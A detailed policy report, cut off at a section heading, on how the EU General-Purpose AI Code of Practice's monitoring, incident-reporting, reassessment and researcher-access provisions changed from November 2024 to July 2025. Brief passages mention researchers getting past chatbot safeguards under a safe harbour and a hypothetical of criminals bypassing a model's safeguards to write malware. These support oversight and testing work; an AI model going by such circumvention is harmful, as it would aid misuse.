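# How the monitoring and serious incident commitments in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice were drafted, November 2024 to July 2025

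## The legal duties, the drafters and the four texts

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that AI companies can follow to show that they comply with parts of the EU AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote three drafts and a final text between October 2024 and July 2025, taking comments from around a thousand participants. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. It contains linked commitments on post-market monitoring (gathering evidence about a model's risks after its release) and on reporting serious incidents (events that lead to certain grave harms).

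The Act itself devotes very few words to either subject, so the drafters had to supply most of the detail.

### What the Act requires

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build it into their own products, which are the systems. A model's provider is whoever develops it and places it on the EU market. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk have extra duties. These are the most advanced models, which could affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 floating point operations, a count of the arithmetic involved, but the provider can contest this. The policy researchers Farrell and Emborg (2025) cited an estimate that 11 providers worldwide had models above this threshold.

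The extra duties are in Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, whether these stem from a model's development, release or use. Article 55(1)(c) requires them to keep track of, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to address them". They must report this "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, and "as appropriate" to national authorities.

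That is nearly all the binding text. Point (c) sets no deadline in days and does not list what a report should include. It also does not explain how a provider would learn of an incident inside a product that another company built. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident, but the legislators wrote that definition for systems, not models. Point (b) does not mention monitoring, but it covers risks from a model's use. Since most use comes after release, the duty plainly continues past that date, though point (b) does not specify how a provider should carry it out.

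Monitoring appears by name only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but don't create duties. According to *Recital 114* of the EU AI Act, providers of these models should continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including for example by" adopting risk-management policies, implementing post-market monitoring and cooperating with others along the supply chain. Because monitoring is an example of how to meet point (b), a provider could read it as optional, though the drafters could also take the wording as an invitation to be specific.

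Recital 115 of the EU AI Act refers to cases in which the development or use of a model "causes" a serious incident, but Article 55 has no such causal test. When drafting began, it was therefore unclear how closely a harm had to be connected to a model before the provider had to report it.

The Act has much more detailed rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes certain recruitment software. Recital 155 calls on all providers of such systems to have a post-market monitoring system. Article 72 requires them to base it on a written plan, and Article 73 governs their incident reports. Neither article applies to general-purpose models as such. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) confirms that the Article 73 reporting duty concerns high-risk systems. The Code's drafters could borrow from these rules, but the Act did not require them to.

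Article 56 of the EU AI Act provides for codes of practice to turn the Act's short duties into usable instructions, and it leaves drafters a great deal of room. It charges the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating codes that cover at least the duties in Article 53 (which binds all providers of general-purpose models) and Article 55. Of the four issues it specifically mentions, two concern documentation and training data. The other two are the identification of systemic risks and the procedures for assessing and managing them, which must be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. Incident reporting is covered only through the general reference to Article 55. Codes must contain "commitments or measures", with key performance indicators (KPIs, measurable targets) "as appropriate", and must take account of the interests of everyone concerned, including affected people.

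Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in Article 55 apply whether or not a provider signs. Until a formal European technical standard exists, a provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with those duties. A provider that does not sign has to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. Under the preambles to all three drafts, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

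Article 56 also required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025. If none was ready by 2 August 2025, when the duties took effect, the Commission could impose common rules itself. The drafters missed the May deadline and finished about three weeks before the August one.

These provisions have barely changed since. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU (2026) adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left Article 55 unchanged and replaced one paragraph of Article 56. The Commission now judges whether a code covers the legal duties, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. Previously the AI Office and the Board made that judgement together.

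### The drafters and the people they consulted

The AI Office organised the work, but the Code was written by thirteen chairs and vice-chairs. The Office appointed them for their expertise and independence, including the absence of financial interests, and for a balance of gender and geography. According to Farrell and Emborg, the posts were unpaid, and a consortium of consultancies, including the French firm Wavestone, provided support. The AI Office also gave legal advice, so a passage in the Code may reflect a lawyer's view of what the Act permits as much as commenters' feedback.

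Four working groups divided the subject. The first dealt with transparency and copyright and plays no part in what follows. The remaining nine drafters shared out systemic risk:

- Working Group 2, on risk assessment, had Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna as chair, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl.
- Working Group 3, on technical safeguards, had the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar.
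- Working Group 4, on governance inside companies, had Marietje Schaake of Stanford University as chair, with Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel.

The European Commission included incident reporting in Working Group 4's remit from the start. Monitoring after release is more closely related to risk assessment. The Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the relevant part of the final text, covers it in Measure 3.5, under the commitment on risk analysis. Measure 1.2 connects the two subjects by requiring signatories, the providers that sign the Code, to use both their monitoring and what they learn about serious incidents in a continuous assessment of risk.

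Comments came in writing and at meetings. An opening consultation, which closed in September 2024, drew 427 written submissions. The drafters counted 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The plenary, the assembly of everyone taking part, opened online on 30 September 2024 with nearly a thousand people, and its members met in working groups after each draft. An organisation could send one representative to each group. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that participants in the November round gave spoken feedback, questioned the chairs and answered the chairs' questions in live polls. The chairs also presented their work to national experts on the AI Board and to members of the European Parliament.

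As the Code's main addressees, providers also attended separate workshops with the chairs in every round. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and the schedule in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the fourth for the week of 24 March 2025. Civil society had fewer separate workshops. Farrell and Emborg mention one, and the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) records a plan for more, with companies that build on other firms' models also invited.

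The Commission promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with plenary participants. People outside the plenary know what a company asked for mainly from documents the company chose to publish, which may not match what its staff pressed for in the workshops.

### Four texts, three structures

The Commission published the four texts over eight months. Their structure changed twice, which makes it easy to mistake a renumbered passage for a new one.

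| Text | Date | Layers | Top-level items | Place of serious incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Measures, sub-measures, with KPIs planned | 22 measures | Measure 18 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Commitments, measures, KPIs | 21 commitments | Commitment 17 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Commitments, measures | 18 commitments | Commitment II.12 |
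| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Commitments, measures | 12 commitments | Commitment 9 of the Safety and Security chapter |

The main source of confusion in comparing the drafts is the word "measure", which changes meaning. In the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a measure is a general promise, the highest level of the structure, and is divided into sub-measures. From December onwards, the general promise is called a commitment, and a measure is one of the specific steps for carrying it out. Measure 18 of the first draft therefore corresponds to Commitment 17 of the second, and a first-draft sub-measure corresponds to a second-draft measure.

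The part of the Code on systemic risk went from 19 commitments in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text. These totals do not show how demanding the Code became, because one commitment can absorb another and keep all its obligations. Serious incident reporting kept its own heading throughout. Monitoring after release never had a top-level heading, so its history has to be traced through provisions with other names.

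KPIs lasted the shortest time of the three layers. Each specific step was meant to come with something measurable (a hypothetical KPI would be the share of incident reports that a provider files on time). In the first two drafts, the drafters said they hoped to use KPIs to make a provider either act or robustly show that severe harm was extremely unlikely. A step aimed at a severe risk might have several KPIs for this purpose. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained preliminary examples, and the drafters asked for comments on them. By March 2025 the drafters had dropped KPIs. In the drafting plan at the front of the third draft, they said that they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead and that readers should not expect KPIs in the final text.

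Article 56 allowed this, since it requires KPIs only "as appropriate". In the copyright section, the responsible chairs explained that they had moved features of some KPIs into the measures. Determining whether something similar happened to the KPIs on monitoring and incidents requires comparing the texts provision by provision.

The July 2025 text is the final version from that drafting round, but later reviews could change it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

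### How to tell why a passage changed

Setting two drafts side by side shows what the drafters altered. It does not show why, and the evidence on that point is uneven.

The best evidence is a *stated reason*, meaning an explanation that the drafters published for a change. The second draft is the richest source because it includes notes headed "Explanation of changes". The drafters wrote that conveying their "motivations and reasoning" was one of their central priorities at that stage. The first draft had no changes to explain, but its open questions to readers show where the drafters were still undecided. With the third draft, they published introductory notes to its sections, two FAQs and an explainer.

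The final text gives less explanation of its changes. According to its recital on serious incidents, information about the events leading up to an incident is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time a provider becomes aware of the harm, which "justifies" keeping track of relevant information beforehand. This is a stated reason for having such a process, but a recital of this kind usually doesn't explain why the wording differs from the draft four months earlier.

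The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the chapter also issued a statement on publication day. They wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" without linking either to a particular measure, and devoted most of the statement to advice for the Commission, such as expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. Their mention of legal constraints is a reason not to assume that every softened passage was a concession to industry.

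An *inferred reason* is weaker, because it rests on an organisation having asked for a change that a later text contains. Each round drew hundreds of submissions, so somebody had probably asked for almost any change the drafters made, and somebody else for the opposite. The drafters may also have reached the same view unprompted, or on legal advice. The inference is somewhat stronger when the new wording closely follows the request's wording, or when several organisations asked for the same specific change. Even then, it shows only that the drafters could have acted on the request, not that they did.

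The timing of the drafts also makes it harder to trace changes to particular requests. Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November 2024, and the second draft appeared three weeks later. The drafters had eight weeks after comments closed on the second draft to produce the third, and more than fourteen after comments closed on the third to produce the final text. In December they cautioned that a suggestion they had adopted might not survive into later drafts, and that where a passage stood unchanged, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". They also attributed missing KPIs to lack of time. The drafters had therefore not necessarily rejected a November request that they left unanswered in December, and a change that appears in March may respond to a request they had not had time to address earlier.

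For some changes, there is neither an explanation from the drafters nor a matching request, so no reason is on record, even if one is easy to think of.

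## What providers must monitor after release

Providers test a model before they release it, but some of its risks depend on how people use it afterwards. Users find ways around its safeguards, and other companies connect it to tools that its developers never tried. All four texts of the Code therefore commit signatories to gathering evidence after release. The texts differ in which risks the commitment covers and how much freedom providers have to choose their methods.

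| Text | Risks under the monitoring duty | Logging of how people use the model | Evidence from business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, Sub-Measure 11.4 | All systemic risks | No mention | No mention |
| Second draft, Measure 10.12 | Those at the highest risk tier; optional below that | Encouragement, for closed models offered through an online interface | Firm: providers must require it in their licences |
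| Third draft, Measure II.4.14 | Any that could become unacceptable; best efforts for lower tiers | One of ten methods to consider | Best efforts to obtain it |
| Final text, Measure 3.5 | Every systemic risk the provider identifies | One of eleven example methods | A possibility, mentioned in a recital |

### A broad duty with little detail

Sub-Measure 11.4 of the European Commission's first draft began by committing signatories, without qualification, to monitor for systemic risks after deployment. This commitment covered every risk on the draft's list: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over autonomous models; the automation of AI research; mass manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Providers could add other risks, such as large-scale surveillance.

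Signatories also promised to set up ways to gather information continuously and to use the results in their risk assessments. A provider that deployed its own AI systems, such as a chatbot, would have to monitor how the model behaved in them. Providers could otherwise decide how to monitor, so a company could have claimed to comply with anything from a large monitoring team to one employee reading the news. The drafters offered examples, such as checking for harmful outputs or investigating wider effects on society, and asked providers to suit their monitoring to their customers and to the way they distributed the model.

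Providers would have to monitor for the risks on the Code's list, so disputes about the list were also disputes about monitoring. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, objected that the first draft neglected proven harms to fundamental rights "in favor of theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". By contrast, a group of providers asked the drafters to remove large-scale discrimination from the list. Their joint response to the second draft, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, argued that this risk depends heavily on how a company builds and deploys a product, which makes it hard to measure in the model alone.

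### Narrower and more detailed in December

The European Commission's second draft narrowed the monitoring duty and added detail to it. Measure 10.12 required monitoring only for systemic risks "at the highest risk tier". For risks below that tier, monitoring was optional, with the draft stating that signatories "may" do it.

The tiers came from the provider's own Safety and Security Framework, its general risk management policy. For each risk, the provider would define levels of danger, for instance by a model's capabilities. At least one had to be a level the provider would consider unacceptable, potentially only without safeguards. The drafters gave a reason for using tiers in evidence collection generally, not in monitoring specifically. They wanted the options to be proportionate to the risks, with "additional focus on the highest tiers".

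Each provider drew its own tiers, so each had some control over where the firm duty began. The drafters also did not specify whether "highest" meant the Framework's top tier or the highest tier the model had reached. If they meant the Framework's top tier, a provider whose model stayed below it for every risk would have had no firm duty to monitor the model outside its own products.

Meanwhile the measure grew from one paragraph to five. Signatories committed to setting up "contractual, technical, or other mechanisms" to learn how customers had integrated the model, how people were using it and with what effects. The drafters also encouraged every provider to consider a list of methods. Some relied on people reporting problems, such as anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who find flaws. Others involved searching software repositories,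 known malware, public forums and social media for traces of the model. The list also included community-run evaluations, support for scientific studies of the model's effects, and investment in new techniques for tracking AI agents built from the model, such as watermarks and digital signatures.

The drafters also encouraged providers of closed models to use "lightweight telemetry (logging)" and data analysis, within the limits of EU privacy law. Customers typically use these models through an API, an online interface to a model running on servers the provider controls, so the provider can in principle record what passes through the interface.

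The drafters made collecting evidence from customers a firm commitment, but only encouraged the logging that an API provider could do itself. Signatories would use and enforce licence agreements requiring the companies that deployed their models to share key evidence about the risks under investigation, while preserving privacy. This applied especially where a provider could not learn enough by other means. Providers could let private individuals opt in to sharing evidence.

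The second draft also proposed three KPIs for monitoring:

- For 75% of risks at the highest tiers, the provider collects evidence with at least three forms of monitoring.
- For 50% of risks at lower tiers, it collects evidence with at least one form.
- 50% of licensees report actionable evidence about risks at the highest tiers.

These targets fitted the measure badly. The target for lower tiers set a number for something the measure made optional. The target for licensees depended on whether they had anything to report. If a model caused no trouble, few licensees would have actionable evidence, and the provider would miss the target because its model was safe. The 75% target was easier to meet, but a provider could have met it with three reporting channels that nobody used.

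In their note on the changes, the drafters stressed that they had not prescribed a "fixed, inflexible and potentially inappropriate single technique", and that providers could fulfil the measure in whatever ways best suited their business model and the setting in which people used the model. This was true of the list of methods, but the licence commitment named a specific technique and required providers to use it.

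### What providers objected to

In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, companies welcomed the measure's references to privacy but wanted the passage on logging removed. They argued mainly that a developer that sells a model to other businesses often cannot see those businesses' data, and that the draft did not explain how a provider should reconcile logging with technology designed to keep such data private. They proposed that providers could instead offer customers tools to scan their own use.

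They also wanted the drafters to make clear that the Code created no general monitoring duty, and cited Article 8 of the Digital Services Act. That article bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store. It doesn't obviously cover AI model providers, and the second draft only encouraged logging. But a company might reasonably have worried that the AI Office would come to expect whatever the Code encouraged. The same paper criticized the draft for not separating what the Act requires from voluntary extras.

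*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another industry paper, went further. It proposed that model providers should only have to receive reports from the companies that build and deploy AI systems, investigate those reports and act on them where appropriate. It argued that doing more would reach into other companies' systems, create privacy problems and conflict with the rules that bind customers in heavily regulated industries. The proposal would have defeated most of the measure's purpose, since a provider would learn only what other companies had noticed and decided to report.

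The position paper used its strongest language about licences. Besides the evidence clause in Measure 10.12, the second draft had a related commitment in Measure 10.5, which required a provider that built no AI systems itself to enforce licence terms under which its licensees tested the model inside a realistic system, to the provider's own standard of rigour. The position paper called this an infringement of contractual freedom. It pointed out that legislators had debated liability for downstream activities at length and rejected it, and it asked the drafters to delete the measure or make it voluntary.

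Industry raised all these objections, including the ones about privacy. Privacy advocates and safety groups may have commented on the monitoring measure in the consultations, but no published objection from either has been found.

### A choice of methods in March

The European Commission's third draft widened the duty again and renamed it post-market monitoring, the term used in the Act. Measure II.4.14 committed signatories to gathering the information they needed to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and in particular to making sure their model did not pose a risk they had defined as unacceptable. For lower risk tiers, they would use best efforts to monitor where this helped them forecast when more dangerous capabilities might arrive, which had been optional in December.

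The drafters gave providers more freedom over monitoring methods. Signatories had to consider "a variety of suitable methods" from a list of ten. Logging came last on the list and applied only where it was technically, legally and commercially feasible. According to the drafters' note, the main change was to "further clarify" that the Code contained no general requirement to use specific techniques such as logging or licensing. Providers could choose methods that suited their capabilities, business model and the risk, while respecting privacy law.

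"Clarify" is a fair description of the change to logging but not of the change to licensing, because the December draft had committed signatories to using and enforcing licences to obtain evidence. The drafters were more candid in their note on Measure II.4.7, the successor to Measure 10.5, where they wrote that they no longer made "information collection through licensing" mandatory.

A softer duty replaced it, under which signatories would use best efforts to get information from licensees, companies building on the model, or end users if other methods did not yield enough. Formal agreements with licensees and requests for the AI Office to help broker cooperation remained as suggestions in material for a future recital. The rule on seeking information from consumers became stricter, because providers now had to let them opt in, which the second draft had only allowed.

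The companies had therefore obtained most of what they asked for on licences and part of what they asked for on logging. The drafters gave flexibility as their reason, which is compatible with the companies' requests, but did not mention those requests. The drafters did not adopt the proposal that providers merely receive reports, and they added two kinds of information that providers had to collect. One was information about breaches of a model's use restrictions and any serious incidents that followed. The other, for closed models, was information about features that outsiders cannot inspect, such as hidden chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer).

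The drafters removed all three monitoring KPIs. They called the KPIs "inflexible and vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a provider could meet the target without achieving its purpose.

The European Commission's third draft says that the drafters "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead, which is only partly true of monitoring. The draft replaced each KPI with a commitment that had no number attached: three methods became "a variety" of methods, a 50% target became best efforts for lower tiers, and a quota became cooperation with licensees. It did strengthen the link between monitoring and the Model Report, the provider's account to the AI Office of how it has handled one model's risks. A provider now had to take its monitoring results into account whenever it updated that report, and had to describe its monitoring procedures in its Framework. The AI Office would therefore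 receive more information about monitoring, but would have no agreed minimum to compare it with.

### A shorter measure in July

Under Measure 3.5 of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a provider must gather information that helps it judge whether a systemic risk might no longer be acceptable and whether it needs to update its Model Report. If a risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 commits the provider to act before proceeding, if necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The best-efforts qualifier now applies only to gathering information for forecasting.

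The duty covers each systemic risk the provider has identified, whatever its tier. Every signatory must include four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination is no longer on the compulsory list, so a provider monitors for it only if the provider identifies it as a systemic risk through its own process. The companies wanted this outcome, which moves the Code further from CDT's position.

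Monitoring must produce information about the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave), affordances (such as the tools it can use) or effects. A provider must also monitor the model inside any AI system that it supplies or deploys itself. The final text dropped the words "as necessary", which had qualified this duty in the third draft. The provider must also "take into account" eleven example methods but need not adopt any of them. The only concrete activity the measure prescribes in detail is giving outside evaluators free access to the model.

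Several duties from March became weaker:

- Collecting information about breaches of use restrictions moved into the list of examples, and so did monitoring hidden chains of thought.
- The commitment to seek evidence from licensees left the measure altogether. A recital recognises the importance of cooperating with them, and adds that this "may involve" agreements to share information.
- The rule that consumers must be able to opt in disappeared along with it.
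- The final list no longer mentions techniques for monitoring individual AI agents, which both earlier lists had included.

Logging, on the other hand, lost the condition that it be commercially feasible, though this makes little difference because logging is only an example of a method. Samwald and colleagues gave no reasons for these changes. Some may result from shortening the text, since the measure now asks for "appropriate" monitoring and leaves most choices of method to the provider. If the AI Office doubts that a provider's monitoring was appropriate, it can ask for a record of the processes and key decisions behind it, which Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep track of. Small and medium-sized companies may ask the AI Office for support.

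### Reassessment every six months

Under Sub-Measure 11.3 of the first draft, signatories would revisit a deployed model's risk assessment at least every six months and update the model's safety report. For the reassessment, they would mainly re-run evaluations (tests of what the model can do) or run better ones. They would revisit the assessment sooner if circumstances changed in a major way or they had reason to doubt their earlier results.

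Measure 6.4 of the second draft kept the six-month interval and added serious incidents, newly discovered flaws in an evaluation and breakthroughs in evaluation science to the reasons for acting early. The drafters said they wanted clear milestones instead of a generic promise to assess risks continuously. They also attached two KPIs. Every six months, a provider would re-run all evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier and half of those relevant to lower tiers, even if neither the model nor its use had changed.

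The *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code* called this "overly burdensome". The companies argued that an arbitrary timetable would divert safety staff from more useful work, and asked for evaluations "tied to material changes". *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objected that the schedule for a separate duty was also "not risk-based". Under that duty, providers would check every six months whether their Framework was adequate and whether they were following it.

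The third draft removed the fixed cycle. The drafters said they preferred "more flexible trigger criteria" to avoid creating unnecessary work. They also noted that some readers had taken the second draft to require a new Model Report every six months. Measure II.8.7 called for an update to the Model Report when a provider had reason to believe that "a material change in the systemic risk landscape" had materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples included a significant change in the model's capabilities, a serious incident, and monitoring results showing that people were using the model in ways the provider had not foreseen.

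This is one of the better-documented changes in the drafting history. The drafters published a reason for it, and the companies had asked for the same thing a few weeks earlier. Both used the phrase "material change", though other respondents may have made the same point.

The change also made monitoring more important, because without a fixed date, a provider has to notice a trigger before it looks again. The same draft had given providers more freedom over how to monitor. The drafters partly made up for this by requiring signatories to continuously review the risk landscape and seek out information that might call for an update.

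The final text, published in July, restored the six-month rule in a narrower form. Measure 7.6 also keeps the triggers for updating a Model Report. A provider must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially undermined. The provider sets some of these triggers itself, because its original report must list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. If the provider is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time".

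A provider must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. This six-monthly update is not required if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer compared with a reference model for every identified risk.

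The update has to rest on a full risk assessment, but the provider can reuse any parts of the previous assessment that still hold. This is lighter than the December proposal to re-run every evaluation for the highest tier. Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 requires simpler evaluations, which may be automated, at trigger points that the provider chooses. These can be dates or events, such as giving more users access.

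The drafters did not publish a reason for bringing the six-month interval back. Its exceptions address the companies' complaint about pointless repetition, since a model that has not changed is exempt. The first draft proposed reviewing the Framework every year, and the second every six months. The final text sets the interval at a year again, or sooner if the provider has grounds to think that the Framework is no longer adequate.

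### The same model with closed and open weights

The hardest case for all four texts was a model whose parameters anyone can download. Suppose two companies release the same model on the same day. One offers it through an API and also runs a chatbot. The other has no products of its own and publishes the parameters, so that people can run the model on their own computers. Both companies place the model in their highest tier for cyber offence and in a lower tier for manipulation. Months later, criminals get past the model's safeguards and use it to write malware, which turns up in public malware collections.

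Under the first draft, both companies would have to monitor for both risks. The API company could check outputs for malicious code and would have to monitor its chatbot. For open-weight providers, the drafters suggested checking whether users kept to the licence, looking for evidence of real-world use and reading scientific analyses of the model. They were evidently unsure about these methods, because they asked readers what could work "without major side effects for the downstream users". Both companies would re-run their evaluations every six months.

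Under the second draft, the API company and the open-weight company would both have to monitor for cyber offence, while monitoring for manipulation would be optional outside the chatbot. The drafters would encourage the API company to log requests, which might reveal the criminals' activity. The open-weight company would have no requests to log, but it could find the resulting malware by searching malware collections, a method listed for all providers. Either company could easily manage three forms of monitoring.

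Their positions differed on the licence terms. The API company has contracts with its business customers and could write reporting duties into them. The open-weight company generally does not know who has downloaded its model, so it could not calculate what percentage of licensees had sent it evidence, let alone raise it to 50%. Measure 10.5 would also have required it to make licensees test the model, and the draft explicitly applied this to companies that only release open models. In the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, the providers called such a requirement contrary to open-source principles and "impossible to comply with".

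The second draft again treated the two companies differently when they retired the model. The API company could stop assessing the model's risks but would have to keep its parameters secure. Under Measure 6.5, the open-weight company would have to continue monitoring. This made some sense because copies of an open model remain in use after its provider stops offering it. The position paper objected that providers that do not deploy their own models cannot monitor them after retirement. That was an overstatement, because a company can search forums and malware collections without access to anyone's data, though such searches would miss most private use.

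The third draft removed the duty to monitor a model after its retirement. The drafters wrote that this duty "seemed hard to implement especially for open-weights models" and was not the best use of resources. The open-weight company would choose methods suited to its release strategy and use best efforts to obtain information from the people building on its model. The API company could decide against logging if other methods served it better, but it would have to collect relevant information about its model's hidden reasoning.

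Under the final text, both companies must monitor for cyber offence and manipulation. The API company must include its chatbot in this monitoring, while logging other customers' requests remains one of several options. The open-weight company can rely only on publicly visible information, if this counts as appropriate monitoring. If each company treats this model as one of its most capable, the six-monthly report will probably be more work for the API company, which is likely to keep upgrading its model. Published parameters do not change, so the open-weight company could often claim the exception for unchanged models, though the AI Office might dispute this if new tools have greatly extended what the model can do.

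If the malware undermined the companies' reasons for considering the risk acceptable, both would still have to reassess the model and update their reports. If they decided the risk was no longer acceptable, the API company could block the accounts involved or withdraw the model. The open-weight company could stop distributing it, but copies people had already downloaded would keep working.

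## Access for outside researchers after release

The final text lets providers choose most of their monitoring methods, but with some exceptions it requires them to give outside researchers free access to their models. This duty became part of monitoring only in the final text. In all three drafts it accompanied a more disputed duty to have outside experts assess a model before its release.

| Text | Commitment it belongs to | Who gets access | What they can study | Longest normal wait before publishing |
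|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, Sub-Measure 17.2 | Independent expert assessment | Possibly independent researchers, the AI Office and others | Not specified | Not specified |
| Second draft, Measure 16.2 | External risk assessment | External assessors | Released models | 60 days, under a KPI |
| Third draft, Measure II.11.2 | Independent external assessors | Non-commercial researchers who meet the provider's criteria | Released models and versions without certain safeguards | 30 days |
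| Final text, Measure 3.5 | Systemic risk analysis, under post-market monitoring | An "adequate number" of independent external evaluators | The most capable released version and the version with the fewest safeguards | 30 business days |

### A loose promise in November

Under Sub-Measure 17.2 of the European Commission's first draft, signatories would enable "meaningful independent testing" of their models after release, "as appropriate". The testing could help signatories assess risks throughout a model's life and identify useful changes to models already in use. For example, a provider could give independent researchers enough access and resources to study its model and assure them that it would not retaliate against legitimate research.

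Nearly all of this was optional. The provider could judge what testing was appropriate, and access, resources and assurances were only examples of what it might offer. The draft described the subject of the research broadly, as the "risks, limitations, and properties" of models, whereas the third draft and the final text tie access to systemic risk.

The drafters had not settled on a method. They asked readers when "research safe harbors" and vulnerability reporting would be appropriate, but did not explain what a safe harbour would involve.

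### What a safe harbour protects against

A safe harbour here is a company's promise not to punish researchers who test its model in good faith and follow agreed rules. For example, a researcher might test whether a chatbot will help someone write malware by trying to get past its safeguards, which the company's terms of use may forbid. The company could close the researcher's account, ending the study, or sue for breach of contract. If the researcher also accessed data or systems without permission, laws against unauthorised computer access might apply.

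The threat can affect research even if the company never acts on it. A university's lawyers may advise against the project, and a researcher who needs continued access has a reason to soften criticism of the company.

A safe harbour removes the threat of legal action by the company. A prosecutor could still bring a case, and a user could still sue over exposed private data, although the company's permission makes it harder to argue that the researcher's access was unauthorised.

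### Deadlines in December

Measure 16.2 of the European Commission's second draft was much firmer. Signatories would ensure "sufficient exploratory assessment" of their models by external assessors after release. What this involved depended on how they had released the model:

- A provider of a closed model would create a safe harbour regime, including "secure and non-restrictive access" to the released model.
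- A provider that released its model under a free and open-source licence would give sufficient access by doing so.
- A provider that published a model's parameters without making it fully open source would facilitate research on it.

Providers could set rules of engagement and take precautions against misuse. They could not otherwise restrict assessors or their publications, as long as the assessors followed a responsible disclosure framework, a procedure for reporting flaws to the provider before making them public. If an assessor sent the provider a report, the provider would include it in the Model Report.

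Under two of the six KPIs, assessors would get access within 30 days of a formal request, barring exceptional circumstances, and could publish their findings after a 60-day notice period. The other four called for published access rules, a bug bounty programme, a safe harbour policy against "legal or financial consequences", and a Model Report that included all independent test results. The KPI on bug bounties went further than the measure, which only encouraged them.

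The 30-day limit mattered most to researchers, because a company can undermine a right of access by answering slowly. After six months, it may already have replaced the model. But the drafters did not specify who could make a request. Measure 16.2 did not repeat their criteria for assessors who worked before release, which included expertise, information security and independence. Read literally, the KPI allowed almost any outsider who claimed to be an independent assessor to expect access within 30 days.

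The drafters wrote that "few respondents objected" to the measure in the first draft, so they had aimed to clarify it by outlining what a safe harbour might entail. That explains why they felt free to continue, but they went beyond clarifying the measure when they added deadlines and a commitment to non-restrictive access. The November text had required so little of providers that the lack of objections was poor evidence that they would accept more.

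### Microsoft's objection

One company, Microsoft, did object to the firmer version. Its paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, is unsigned, but the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of lobbying, identifies Microsoft as the company behind it in the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026). Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to Germany's economy ministry on 10 February 2025, almost four weeks after comments to the drafters had closed and a month before the third draft appeared. Microsoft may have made the same argument to the drafters directly, but this document shows only what it told a national government.

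Microsoft argued that the draft went "far beyond the still-evolving norms" for outside testing. Under those norms, companies gave access to select assessors, with strict guidelines and with restrictions to protect security and confidentiality. Microsoft wanted the Code to recognise other approaches that did not require unrestricted access, such as external research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties.

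Microsoft had a point about the wording, because access cannot be "non-restrictive" and also subject to rules of engagement, and the draft did not make clear which restrictions a provider could impose. A company would reasonably want to know who researchers were before giving them access to a dangerous model. Microsoft's appeal to existing norms is less convincing, because those norms let the company choose who examines its product and on what terms, which is a large part of what independent testing is meant to change.

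Other companies may have cared less about this provision. Google's *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, also about the second draft, objected to mandatory third-party risk assessments because they could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. It did not mention researcher access after release.

The case for access is harder to document because researchers and civil society seem to have published no submissions about the safe harbour itself. The closest is the Ada Lovelace Institute's statement on the third draft. The institute, a British research organisation, called independent external assessment "a critical mechanism to ensure meaningful scrutiny" and welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to opt out of it, but those changes concerned assessment before release.

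The argument applies at least as well after release. Assessors who work before launch have limited time, and the company usually decides what they examine. Researchers can study a released model for as long as it is in use and ask questions its developer did not think of. They can also check the developer's published safety claims, but only if they can report an unwelcome result without losing their access or facing a lawsuit.

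### A research programme in March

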